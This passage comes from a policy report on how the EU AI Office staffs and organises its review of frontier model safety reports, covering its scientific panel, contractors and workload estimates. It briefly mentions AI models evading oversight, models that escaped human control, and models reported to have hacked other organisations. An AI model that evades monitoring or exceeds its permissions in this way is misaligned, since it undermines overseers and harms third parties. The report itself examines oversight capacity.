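The Commission also has to manage conflicts of interest. People who have built or tested the most capable models have often worked for the companies the Office supervises, and may want to return. Conflict-of-interest rules apply to the new posts, according to the July call.

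### Two leadership posts stayed empty

The AI Safety unit had no head for its first 18 months. In June 2024, Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024) relayed a report that the job would go to Dragoș Tudorache, who had co-led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, but he did not take it up. The Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse in December 2025, as Bertuzzi reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (2025).

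The post was vacant the whole time experts were drafting the Code of Practice, and for the first four months in which providers of new systemic-risk models had to comply with the Act. OpenAI released GPT-5 during those four months, so the unit may have received some of its first safety documents before it had a permanent head.

The post of lead scientific adviser took even longer to fill. The adviser is supposed to lead the Office's scientific work on general-purpose models and work closely with the AI Safety unit on testing them. The Commission appears to have looked among its own staff first, as MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser* reported.

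Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations objected in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. They argued that the Commission was very unlikely to have a highly qualified AI scientist on its staff already. They also thought the choice would affect later hiring, because good scientists would be less willing to join an office without a respected scientist in charge.

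The Commission advertised the post in November and December 2024 and received dozens of applications. It had not chosen anyone by May 2025, when a senior official told Kroet that recruitment was continuing. The post was also vacant when Delescluse took over the AI Safety unit.

In July 2026, about two years after the Office opened, Politis reported that the job of Lead Scientific Advisor had gone to Alessandro Abate. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* says that the role includes supporting the scientific assessment of general-purpose models. Abate is an Oxford professor who studies the verification and control of stochastic systems, which behave partly at random. Verification researchers look for ways to prove that a system will stay within set limits.

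This is useful training for judging whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions. But the evidence in a Model Report is mostly test results rather than proofs, so the adviser will still need colleagues who have run such tests. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* also lists Abate as a panel member.

It is hard to tell how much damage the vacancies did. The Office recruited Brauner, Möller and Grosse-Holz while both posts were empty, but the lack of scientific leadership may have discouraged others. The vacancies also left junior staff with no permanent superior in their own unit to settle technical disagreements. Delescluse's background is two decades in digital policy, according to Bertuzzi, so the Office spent another seven months with a policy specialist in charge of the unit and nobody in its most senior scientific post.

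### The skills a Model Report calls for

No single expert can judge a whole Model Report. The technology specialist profile in the July 2026 call has ten sub-profiles, most of which correspond to something a provider has to document. The table matches the main parts of a report with the specialists the Commission was seeking.

| Part of the Model Report | What the reviewer has to judge | Relevant specialists in the hiring call |
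|---|---|---|
| Architecture, training and model specification | Whether the description is complete and technically plausible | Machine learning, AI infrastructure |
| Evaluation methods and elicitation | Whether the tests drew out the model's full abilities | Model evaluation and adversarial testing |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Whether the model would give an attacker significant help | Experts in these weapons who also understand AI |
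| Cyberattacks | Whether the test challenges resemble real attacks | Cybersecurity research, offensive capability assessment |
| Loss of control | Whether the model could evade oversight | Alignment, interpretability, safety monitoring |
| Harmful manipulation | Whether studies of people's behaviour support the conclusion | Social scientists who can run experiments and surveys |
| Security measures | Whether the expected attackers could steal the model | Model weight security, security auditing |
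| Justification for release | Whether the evidence supports the decision | Risk assessment, auditing |
| Plans for the next six months | How soon the model might reach a higher risk tier | Forecasting |

Alignment is the work of making a model pursue the goals its developers intend. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

Some parts of the documentation need at least two kinds of reviewer. A specialist in model evaluation who reviewed the hacking challenges in METR's example Framework could notice that the company gave the model too few attempts or poor tools. Someone with experience of real attacks would need to judge whether the challenges resembled them. The same evaluation specialist could help review a test of biological knowledge, but the second reviewer would need to be a biologist.

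The strongest public evidence of expertise concerns cybersecurity. According to Agence Europe, Virkkunen answered that most staff have technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". This seems to refer to the AI Safety unit, in which case at least 21 people there had technical backgrounds. Luca Massarelli, a technology specialist at the Office, is on loan from a national government and has worked in national cyber defence, according to the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile*.

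The Office also has some experience in testing models, at least through Grosse-Holz. Much less is public about the other areas. The reported part of Virkkunen's answer does not mention expertise in biological or chemical weapons, manipulation or loss of control. The unit may well have it, since a "technical background" could be in biology as well as programming.

The Commission may have listed a skill in the hiring call because nobody in the unit had it or because it wanted more people who did, so the call is not proof that the unit lacked those skills. It does show that the Commission knows which kinds of expertise it needs, including some that a conventional team of lawyers and software engineers would probably lack.

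Outside judgments of the unit's skills are mostly cautious. In May 2026, Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, called the Office "an unknown quantity" in The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. The *New York Times* report, which Uuk summarised that autumn, found the Office was still building the technical know-how it needed for enforcement. Neither Law nor the report identified which skills were missing.

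The Commission could answer much of this by publishing how many of its reviewers specialise in each of the four main risks, which would reveal nothing about any company's model. Without such figures, providers may be the first to notice a gap in expertise. If the Office asked a company detailed questions about its hacking tests but only general ones about its biology tests, the company could guess that the biology section of its next report would get the least scrutiny.

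## The scientific panel and other outside experts

The AI Office can get help from people it does not employ. The largest group is the scientific panel of 60 independent experts, most of whom have other jobs. The Office can also hire contractors, and it works with other public bodies in the EU and abroad.

### What the panel does

Article 68 of the AI Act provides for the panel, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) contains the detailed rules. The panel can warn the Office about dangerous models, help develop ways of testing models, and advise on which models carry systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). National authorities that supervise AI products can also ask for the panel's help, so the Office has to share the experts with the member states.

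The panel's listed tasks do not include reviewing Model Reports. The list is open-ended, so the Office could ask panel members to help with a difficult report, but the AI Safety unit will have to do the routine reading.

For each task, the Commission can appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. It chooses them in consultation with the panel's chair, based on their expertise, availability and possible conflicts of interest. If every member worked on one task at a time, the panel could handle 20 at once. The real number will be much lower, because some members will be busy and others will lack the relevant expertise.

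The Commission pays panel members only when they are rapporteurs or contributors on a task that the Office requested. It reimburses travel but does not pay them for attending meetings. The rules set no minimum number of hours, and members may not delegate their responsibilities.

### A panel that arrived ten months late

The Commission opened applications to the scientific panel on 16 June 2025 and closed them on 14 September (European Commission, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025). It appointed the members on 1 June 2026, more than eight months after the deadline and ten months after the duties for providers began to apply.

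*EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models during the year before its enforcement powers began. The panel did not exist for ten of those twelve months.

The panel held its first regular meeting remotely and first met in person on 23 November 2026. Its members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. By mid-November, both were representing the panel at meetings with the Commission's other advisory bodies (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

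### Nationality quotas

The regulation requires at least four-fifths of the panel's members to come from the EU or from Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. Each of these countries should have one to three members. The Commission can leave a country out if nobody suitable applies, or if including it would leave the panel without important expertise.

Zenner (2025), who runs Axel Voss's office in the European Parliament, criticised these quotas in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* before the Commission made its choice. He wrote that member states had pressed the Commission to include the quotas, and he doubted that every country as small as Malta or Cyprus would have someone who understood the most advanced models. He wanted the Commission to use the exception and pick the best people from anywhere, including younger researchers who could "actually do the work".

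The Commission appointed at least one member from every EU country. In its published list, 49 of the 60 members come from the EU, Norway or Iceland, one more than the minimum. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden each have three members, the maximum for one country. Because the panel is so close to both limits, the quotas probably kept out some strong candidates. Hundreds of people applied, according to Zenner, and qualified applicants who were not selected went on a reserve list from which the Commission can replace members who leave.

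The panel's nationality quota does not restrict where members work. Mantas Mazeika, one of two Lithuanians on the panel, is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, according to CAIS (2026). Haralambos Mouratidis, the only Greek member, directs a data science institute in England, according to the University of Essex's *Essex professor chosen for AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026). A member from a small country may therefore have spent years at a leading research centre abroad.

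### The members' expertise

Applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, and had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) listed them:

- evaluating models, including studies of how much they help people cause harm;
- methods of risk assessment;
- technical safeguards and company risk management;
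- misuse and other risks from a model's use, including weapons and manipulation;
- cyberattacks carried out with AI;
- protecting models against theft and leaks;
- risks that emerge from a model's own behaviour, such as deception;
- measuring training compute.

The scientific panel's areas of expertise match the parts of a Model Report quite closely. Most members are academics, and the rest work for public bodies, independent research groups or civil society. Ten members, including Mario Fritz of the CISPA information security centre in Germany, belong to ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers (ELLIS, 2026). The panel also includes two biosecurity specialists, Cassidy Nelson and Jassi Pannu. The AI Safety unit's own expertise in biosecurity is hard to judge from outside.

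The Medical University of Vienna's *Matthias Samwald appointed to the EU AI Act's scientific panel* (2026) calls the panel the AI Act's central technical advisory body. Samwald, who works at the university, and fellow panel member Yoshua Bengio helped write the Code of Practice's safety chapter. Their knowledge will be useful when a company and the Office disagree about what the chapter requires, but they may be less willing than others to conclude that it requires too little.

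The field is small, and many panel members already know one another. Five, including Ó hÉigeartaigh, have worked at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, according to the university. Experts who have worked together can start quickly, but they may share blind spots.

The panel gives the Office access to people it would struggle to hire. The Office's July 2026 job call was open only to EU citizens, while the panel has two members each from Britain, Canada and the United States. Professors and well-paid researchers can also join without giving up their jobs, moving to Brussels or accepting a Commission salary.

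### Ties to AI companies

A panel member may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models during the two-year term. Members also may not have contracts with providers if those contracts could affect their independence. Without that condition, the rule would prohibit even a paid ChatGPT subscription.

Past employment is allowed, but members have to declare it. The declaration form covers jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts and research funding from the previous five years, as well as current investments above a certain value. Members must also disclose relevant interests of their spouse, children and parents. The Commission has to publish the declarations, so outsiders can look for conflicts it has missed.

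Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, for example, used to work at OpenAI. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested OpenAI's models before their release. People like them know how an AI company makes its safety decisions and where its tests are likely to be weak. They may also have friends at the company, or hope to work with it again.

The ban on contracts applies to the individual expert. If a company funds a member's research group, the member has to declare the money, but the rules do not automatically exclude that person from the panel. The secretariat, which the Office runs jointly with the Commission's Joint Research Centre, has to decide whether the member can work on a particular task.

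Zenner argued that industry ties are acceptable if enough members have none and the panel is impartial as a group. This is a reasonable standard for a vote of all 60 members. It is less reasonable for tasks done by only three people, especially if nobody else on the panel can see the company's documents. For those tasks, the Office needs to assess each person's ties separately.

The panel's independence from the Office is also open to question, because one member, Alessandro Abate, is the Office's lead scientific adviser. Article 68, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, forbids members to take instructions from anyone in their panel work.

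### How a qualified alert works

A qualified alert is the panel's strongest tool, because it obliges the Office to make a decision. The procedure has six steps:

1. **A member starts work on an alert.** Members can do this at any time, without the Office's permission. If at least three members want to question companies or other outsiders, the chair can ask the secretariat to organise a hearing.
2. **The members write down their case.** They need reason to suspect either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model. The alert must give the provider's contact details, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.
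3. **The panel votes.** An alert needs a simple majority of all members, which means at least 31 of the 60.
4. **The panel sends the alert to the Office.** It uses a secure online system, through which it can later correct or withdraw the alert.
5. **The Office has two weeks to decide what to do.** It can ask for more information, and the two weeks start only when the alert is complete.
6. **The Office acts or closes the alert.** It can start the process of demanding documents, testing the model or requiring changes, but must tell the AI Board first. The secretariat then appoints three panel members to advise on the action.

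An alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk. For example, panel members might discover that a freely downloadable model gives detailed help with making a biological weapon. If the developer trained it with too little compute to reach the legal threshold and has not signed the Code of Practice, the Office may have received no safety documents about it. An alert could bring the model to the Office's attention, and designation would require the developer to assess and reduce the risk.

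The vote may be hard to win on a specialised subject. Most of the 31 members who support an alert about a biological risk will have no training in biology and will have to trust a few colleagues. The panel's rules of procedure must cover votes by silence, in which members who do not object count as agreeing, which could make a majority easier to reach. Members are not paid for work on alerts they begin on their own initiative.

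No qualified alert had become public by early December 2026. The panel may not have issued any, or the Office may have kept them confidential. The regulation requires the Secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for trade secrets and the EU's strategic interests, but does not mention alerts. It also does not require the Office to give reasons for closing an alert. If the Office dismissed a well-founded warning, the public might never find out unless a panel member spoke up, and confidentiality rules would limit what that member could reveal.

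Alerts also matter less now that the Office has its full powers, because it can investigate a model without one. They are most useful when the Office has overlooked a risk or is reluctant to act on it.

### When members can see confidential documents

The panel can ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider. Before it can do so, the Commission must have appointed a rapporteur for the task, and at least a third of the panel's members (20 if all seats are filled) must authorise the request. The rapporteur must then show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request covers no more than necessary.

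The Office decides within two weeks of receiving a complete request and must give reasons if it refuses. If it agrees, the Commission sends the demand to the provider. The rapporteur must promise to use the documents only for the stated purpose and explain how they will stay confidential. The Office can still withhold them if it foresees a security risk.

Only the rapporteur and the contributors get access to the documents, and only for a limited time. If three people used them to prepare an alert, at least 28 of the 31 members needed to approve it would not have seen the evidence. They would have to rely on whatever summary their colleagues could give without revealing trade secrets.

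The regulation does not describe any routine access for panel members to the Model Reports that the Office has. Every member has signed a confidentiality declaration, so the Office could perhaps share a report with those it appoints to a task, but it has not said whether it does.

Some restrictions are justified because a Model Report can contain details that would help someone steal a model or get around its safeguards, and those details would be hard to protect if 60 people in dozens of workplaces had them. But the procedure is too slow for a quick second opinion. A reviewer in the AI Safety unit who has doubts about a biology test needs to be able to show it to a biologist on the panel within days.

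### The panel's first six months

On 9 October 2026, the panel held a special meeting with Commissioner Virkkunen about models that had escaped human control. Members also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, and whether models are becoming harder to monitor.

Afterwards, the panel contributed questions to the Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. This is the clearest public example of the panel helping with enforcement. It was also a good use of part-time experts, since someone who knows how such incidents happen can suggest a useful question in a few minutes.

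The panel's longer-term work has barely begun. At the meeting on 23 November, almost a quarter of the way through their two-year term, members were still deciding what to do first on evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

### Contractors

The Office can also pay outside companies and research groups for technical work. In the summer of 2025, the Commission invited bids for contracts called *Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, worth about €9 million in total. Five of the six parts covered risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and wider social harms. The sixth was for software to test AI agents.

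Under these contracts, specialists work out how a model could cause serious harm and develop tests for it. The Commission budgeted roughly €101,000 a year for each of its own contract staff. At that rate, €9 million would pay for about 90 people for a year. Contractors can offer higher salaries, however, because they are not bound by the Commission's pay scales.

EU financial rules allow the Commission to contract out technical and preparatory work, but not the exercise of public authority or discretionary judgement. A contractor could build a hacking test, run it on a model and explain the results, but the Commission must decide whether the provider broke the law, what the provider has to change and how much to fine it. The AI Act also allows the Commission to appoint independent experts, including panel members, to test a model on its behalf.

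The Office therefore needs staff who can tell whether a contractor has done good work. If nobody in the AI Safety unit understood a biology test well enough to question it, the contractor's opinion would largely determine the Commission's formal decision.

### Evaluators that companies hire

The Code of Practice usually requires companies to use outside evaluators. These evaluators can reduce the Office's workload if their results are trustworthy, but each company chooses its own evaluators.

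On 15 July 2026, the Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says evaluators should know the relevant subject, be able to test models well, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts suggested changes to the criteria for financial and managerial independence, and the Office said its views could still change.

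Financial independence is hard to define when a developer pays for the testing of its own model. Few organisations are qualified to do this work, so the same one could test a model for its developer, work for the Office under a separate contract and employ a member of the scientific panel. The Office should check for such overlaps before it treats the test results, the contractor's work and the panel member's advice as independent opinions.

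### Other public bodies

The Joint Research Centre is the Commission's science service. Its clearest role in this work is helping to run the panel's secretariat, which checks for conflicts of interest and handles requests from national authorities. Because the Centre is part of the Commission, it can give technical advice without a public tender.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and its fundamental rights agency have permanent seats on the Advisory Forum, which the Commission set up alongside the panel. The Forum's other members come from industry, civil society and academia, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Forum advises on the AI Act in general. Companies are represented on it, so it would be a poor place to discuss a competitor's confidential safety documents.

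The Office represents the EU in an international network of government AI institutes. The network was founded in November 2024, and its first members included Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States. The institutes have run joint tests to compare their methods. This cooperation can help a small unit learn from people who have tested many advanced models.

The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if they have agreed to protect it. The UK's AI Security Institute does not regulate companies, so it is unclear whether the Office could send the institute a Model Report without the provider's consent. The Office could still ask the institute how it would design a particular test, as long as the question revealed nothing confidential.

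## How much review work there is and how many people it needs

On moderate assumptions, reviewing a year's worth of safety documents takes about 14 full-time specialists, which looks manageable for an AI Safety unit of around 40 people. But the estimate ranges from 2 reviewers to more than 100, depending mostly on how closely the Office reads each report.

The calculation adds up four kinds of work:

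*reviewers needed = (reports × hours each + updates × hours each + incidents × hours each + information requests × hours each) ÷ productive hours per reviewer per year*

The Commission has not published how many Model Reports it receives or how long its staff spend on them. Most of the inputs to this estimate are therefore assumptions, which readers can replace if they have better figures.

### Providers, releases and pages

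CSET's four examples of models above the compute threshold came from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, so a count of providers can start with those four. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral probably belong in the count too, as do the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot. Fortune (2026) names DeepSeek among the companies the Office will monitor, and The Next Web reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Training a model of that size may well have taken more than 10^25 operations, but this depends on how much data Moonshot used and how many of the parameters are active at a time.

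That makes ten companies, six of which are included on an educated guess. The low case uses five. The high case uses 15, because more companies will cross a fixed threshold as computing power gets cheaper.

Releases are harder to count. OpenAI released GPT-5 soon after the duties began in August 2025, and by July 2026 its flagship was GPT-5.6 Sol. The version numbers suggest up to six updates in a year, though companies skip numbers and some updates are too small to need their own Model Report. Other developers probably release less often. If three leading companies each filed six reports a year and the other seven each filed two, the Office would receive 32 a year. That is an average of 3.2 per provider, which the middle case rounds to three.

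The length of Model Reports is also confidential. The nearest public equivalent is the system card, a safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. System cards vary widely in length, so the three cases use lengths of 60, 120 and 240 pages. Model Reports may be longer than system cards, since they must include details that a company can leave out of a public document.

### How long one report takes

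Reading the report takes less work than the rest of the review, in which the reviewers check the evidence on each of the four main risks, question the company and write up their conclusions. The table assumes that a specialist reads four pages an hour and that more people read the report in the more thorough cases.

| Hours per report (all assumed) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 60 pages × 2 readers ÷ 4 = 30 | 120 × 3 ÷ 4 = 90 | 240 × 4 ÷ 4 = 240 |
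| Checking evidence on the four main risks | 4 × 25 = 100 | 4 × 60 = 240 | 4 × 150 = 600 |
| Security, justification, questions and write-up | 20 | 70 | 160 |
| Total | 150 | 400 | 1,000 |

With 150 hours, a little under four weeks of one person's time, reviewers could find missing parts and obvious contradictions. With 400 hours, a specialist could spend a week and a half on each risk and follow the company's reasoning. With 1,000 hours, the team could also ask for the underlying records and reanalyse some of the results.

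### The low, middle and high cases

The other inputs follow the Code's timetable where possible. In the middle case, each provider sends one Framework update and two Model Report updates a year.

The first weeks of enforcement provide some evidence on information requests. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026 and notes that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. The news site Forkast gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because his firm represents providers. Forkast reports over 30 recipients, with one set of questions on safety and security and another on copyright and transparency. This section's estimate counts only requests about safety, because lawyers can handle most of the rest.

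| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Providers | 5 | 10 | 15 | Partly counted, partly assumed |
| Reports per provider | 2 | 3 | 5 | Assumed, with version numbers as a guide |
| Hours per report | 150 | 400 | 1,000 | Assumed |
| Updates per provider | 2 | 3 | 4 | Assumed from the Code's timetable |
| Hours per update | 30 | 80 | 200 | Assumed |
| Incidents a year, all providers | 3 | 12 | 40 | Assumed |
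| Hours per incident | 50 | 100 | 250 | Assumed |
| Information requests per provider | 1 | 2 | 4 | Assumed after the August 2026 round |
| Hours per request | 60 | 80 | 150 | Assumed |
| Productive hours per reviewer | 1,400 | 1,200 | 1,000 | Assumed |

Productive hours are the hours a reviewer can spend on these documents. They are fewer than the about 1,700 hours a reviewer works in a year, because reviewers also have to attend meetings, train, write guidance and develop tests.

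| Hours of work a year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Reports | 10 × 150 = 1,500 | 30 × 400 = 12,000 | 75 × 1,000 = 75,000 |
| Updates | 10 × 30 = 300 | 30 × 80 = 2,400 | 60 × 200 = 12,000 |
| Incidents | 3 × 50 = 150 | 12 × 100 = 1,200 | 40 × 250 = 10,000 |
| Information requests | 5 × 60 = 300 | 20 × 80 = 1,600 | 60 × 150 = 9,000 |
| Total | 2,250 | 17,200 | 106,000 |
| **Reviewers needed** | **about 2** | **about 14** | **106** |

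The low and high cases are both unlikely, because each would require every assumption to be wrong in the same direction. Starting from the middle case and changing one input at a time is more useful.

| Input changed | Reviewers needed at its low value | Reviewers needed at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per report (150 to 1,000) | 8 | 29 |
| Providers (5 to 15) | 8 | 21 |
| Reports per provider (2 to 5) | 11 | 21 |
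| Productive hours (1,400 to 1,000) | 12 | 17 |
| Hours per update (30 to 200) | 13 | 17 |

Each of the other inputs changes the result by about three reviewers or fewer. In the middle case, doubling the length of every report adds only about two.

The number of reviewers needed depends mostly on the hours spent on each report, which are largely the Office's choice. A unit of 40 could give every report a quick check with people to spare. Thorough reviews would take 29 of them, and the unit also needs managers, administrators and people who build tests. Much of the disagreement about staffing is therefore about what counts as a review.

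### Why the yearly average misleads

The calculation spreads the work evenly over the year, but competing companies often release models within weeks of one another. Suppose five of the 30 reports in the middle case arrive in the same two weeks. Reviewing them would take 2,000 hours. At 1,200 productive hours a year, a reviewer has about 23 hours a week for these documents, so a team of 14 would need six weeks, even if it reviewed nothing else. Finishing in three weeks would take 29 people.

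The number of specialists is an even tighter limit. Those five reports would need 300 hours of work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which would take a single specialist 13 weeks even if cybersecurity experts had time to spare.

Incidents can cluster too. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company. The Office can also create peaks in its own workload, because when it sends questions to more than 30 providers at once, the replies tend to arrive together.

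Delay makes a review less useful. A company that releases three models a year replaces each one after about four months, so a six-week review takes up more than a third of the time that a model is the company's newest. A late review still has some value, because customers may keep using the old model, the company may reuse its test methods, and the model can serve as a reference that exempts later ones from some duties. But the reviewer can no longer influence the original release, and the report on the next model may already be waiting.

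One contested case can disrupt the whole schedule. Six reviewers working on it for half a year would use 3,600 productive hours, enough to review nine reports in the middle case. The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act suggests that cases can last much longer. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the act's obligations taking effect in August 2023, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these early proceedings produced a fine in the first year.

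### The AI systems that the Digital Omnibus added

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of July 2026 amendments, added AI systems to the models the Office supervises. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and Parliament approved it on 16 June, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The Office supervises ChatGPT because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model. Uuk reported in October 2026 that the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which would be enough on its own to put it under the Office. National authorities usually supervise chatbots that other companies build on OpenAI models. They also keep some systems that would otherwise move to the Office, including those of border control authorities and financial institutions, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator.

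The work goes well beyond reading documents. The financial statement in the Council of the European Union document, which accompanied the November 2025 proposal, lists these tasks, among others:

- examining documentation, datasets and, where necessary, the source code of high-risk systems;
- supervising tests in real-world conditions;
- dealing with complaints and serious incidents;
- checking systems that a provider has classified as not high-risk;
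- imposing corrective measures and penalties.

The proposal also made the Commission responsible for testing certain high-risk systems before release. The Commission could delegate this testing to outside assessment bodies at the provider's expense, which would save staff time.

The Commission wanted 53 full-time staff for this work, more than the AI Safety unit had when enforcement began. In a presentation to member states, which the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) reproduces, the Commission estimated that leaving the work to national authorities would have taken 117 people across the EU. Some of the saving is plausible, because 27 countries do not each need an expert on the same AI system. But a staff of 53 would have little spare capacity if there are more systems than expected.

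Most of the work is still to come. The duties for high-risk systems have been postponed to December 2027 and August 2028, and the Commission expected to open its sandbox in 2028. The Office may be able to hire staff before the work peaks if the posts planned for 2027 stay in the budget.

The Commission argued that the two jobs would support each other, since people who have assessed a model already know a lot about the products built on it. This is true of the technical work, but it will not help much if the same specialist has to handle a chatbot complaint and a new Model Report in the same week. If reviewers in the middle case spent a fifth of their productive time on AI systems, the Office would need 18 of them instead of 14.

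Besides reviewing documentation, the Office represents the Commission at the OECD, the G7, the G20 and the Council of Europe, works with the European standards bodies and coordinates the network of publicly supported AI Factories, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). Staff outside the AI Safety unit can do much of this work, but negotiating test standards requires people who understand testing. The Office has also opened separate channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, and someone with technical knowledge has to decide which messages deserve attention.

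### The targets that others propose

Axel Voss made the most ambitious proposal in December 2024, calling for more than 200 people in the AI Safety and the Regulation and Compliance units by the end of 2025, most of them working on the most advanced models. That is nearly three times as many as the two units had in July 2026.

He based the number on two comparisons. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, had grown to over 150 people without any law to enforce, and the Commission had promised about 200 for its Digital Services Act team. Neither comparison uses a count of the documents the AI Office has to review.

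By August 2025 the UK institute had grown further, to around 250 people, according to Transformer. About 90 of them were technical staff, more than twice the AI Safety unit's entire headcount. The institute does research and tests models itself, so its size is a better guide to how many people hands-on testing needs than to how many are needed to read reports. It also had advantages that the Office would not gain from more posts. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that it operates like a start-up within government, and it can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles.

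The Digital Services Act team is a closer comparison in one respect, because it also has to take on large, well-funded companies. This supports the case for more lawyers and investigators. But that team deals with matters such as content moderation and deceptive design, which require different skills from testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Christoph points out that the team also had experience from years of competition cases, which the AI Office lacks.

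The think tank Pour Demain proposed having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph reports this target but not the calculation behind it. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked for the same number in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), an article on a Czech website.

The target of 160 people makes sense only under demanding assumptions. If half were technical reviewers, they would have 96,000 productive hours a year at the middle-case rate, which is more than five times the middle-case workload and close to the high case. The Office could need that many people by 2030 if the number of providers and releases kept rising and it wanted to examine every report in depth. Some of them would also have to test models directly, which the formula leaves out. Going from 36 to 160 people in four years would require growth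 of about 45% a year, which is doubtful given the Commission's slow hiring.

Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, who helped lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, proposed different targets of 100 people in the AI Safety unit and 200 working on the AI Act as a whole, according to GPAI Oversight, an anonymous website. The site is unreliable on staffing. In March 2026, it described the post of head of the AI Safety unit as vacant, three months after Delescluse was appointed to it.

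These targets all call for a bigger Office, but they are not independent evidence. Voss took his from other bodies, and advocates of a bigger Office may well have borrowed from one another. More staff may not solve every problem. In autumn 2026, Voss complained that the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such a fast-moving technology, according to Uuk's summary of a Politico report.

### The case for a small team

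One can reasonably argue that the Office needs far fewer than 160 people. It supervises perhaps ten companies with systemic-risk models, and under the Code those companies run the tests, usually pay for outside evaluators and have to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The Office only has to check their work, much as an auditor checks a company's accounts without redoing the bookkeeping.

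The Office could also review some reports in more depth than others. Suppose it gave eight of the 30 middle-case reports the full 1,000 hours and the other 22 a quick review of 150 hours each. That would take 11,300 hours, slightly less than giving all 30 the middle-case 400, so a team of 14 reviewers could do it. This is a better plan than giving every report the same amount of time, especially when many releases are minor variations on earlier models.

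The comparison with audits is limited because financial auditors work with long-established standards and can check many figures against bank records, while methods for testing AI models are still changing and most of the evidence comes from the company. Outside evaluators help if they are independent, but Christoph considers qualified ones even scarcer than the Office's own staff. The Office may have no outside evaluators to rely on for models that count as similarly safe to an earlier one.

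Selective review also depends on choosing the right eight reports. Reviewers can pick some in advance, such as reports on the most capable new models, reports on models with unusual designs, and reports from companies with recent incidents. For the rest, they have to rely on the quick review to reveal a problem. If a company left out an awkward test result but wrote an otherwise tidy report, that report could easily end up among the 22 that get only a quick review.

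## Checking a Model Report: what can be judged from the documents

A careful reader can often show that a Model Report is weak, but can rarely confirm that a convincing one is accurate. The reader can see when a test is missing or a threshold is unexplained, but may not be able to tell that a test was badly run if the company describes it well.

The Code lists what a Model Report must contain but does not specify how the Office should review it. The seven checks in this table follow from the Code's requirements. The simplest come first, so reviewers can send back an obviously deficient report before specialists spend weeks on it.

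| Check | Strong answer | Weak answer | Can a reader without the model tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the report complete? | Every required item, with reasons for any gap | The right headings with a sentence or two under each | Yes, except for results the company left out |
| 2. Does it match the company's Framework? | The same tiers, tests and safeguards, with departures explained | Promised tests are missing, or the tiers have changed | Yes |
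| 3. Do the scenarios cover the named risks? | An attacker, the steps to cause harm and the model's part in each | "Criminals could misuse the model for hacking" | Mostly, with knowledge of the subject |
| 4. Could the tests have found the dangerous ability? | Evidence that the company tried hard to make the model succeed | A low score and little about the method | A weak answer is visible; a strong one needs checking |
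| 5. Is the safety margin justified? | A figure based on past errors | "We took a conservative approach" | Yes for the reasoning, no for whether the margin is big enough |
| 6. Did the company test the safeguards? | Results of determined attacks on the version it released | A list of safeguards | Yes, but not whether the safeguards would survive a new attack |
| 7. Who assessed the work independently? | A named evaluator, its terms and its full findings | The company's summary of what outsiders found | Only if the company or the evaluator discloses the terms |

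### Completeness and consistency

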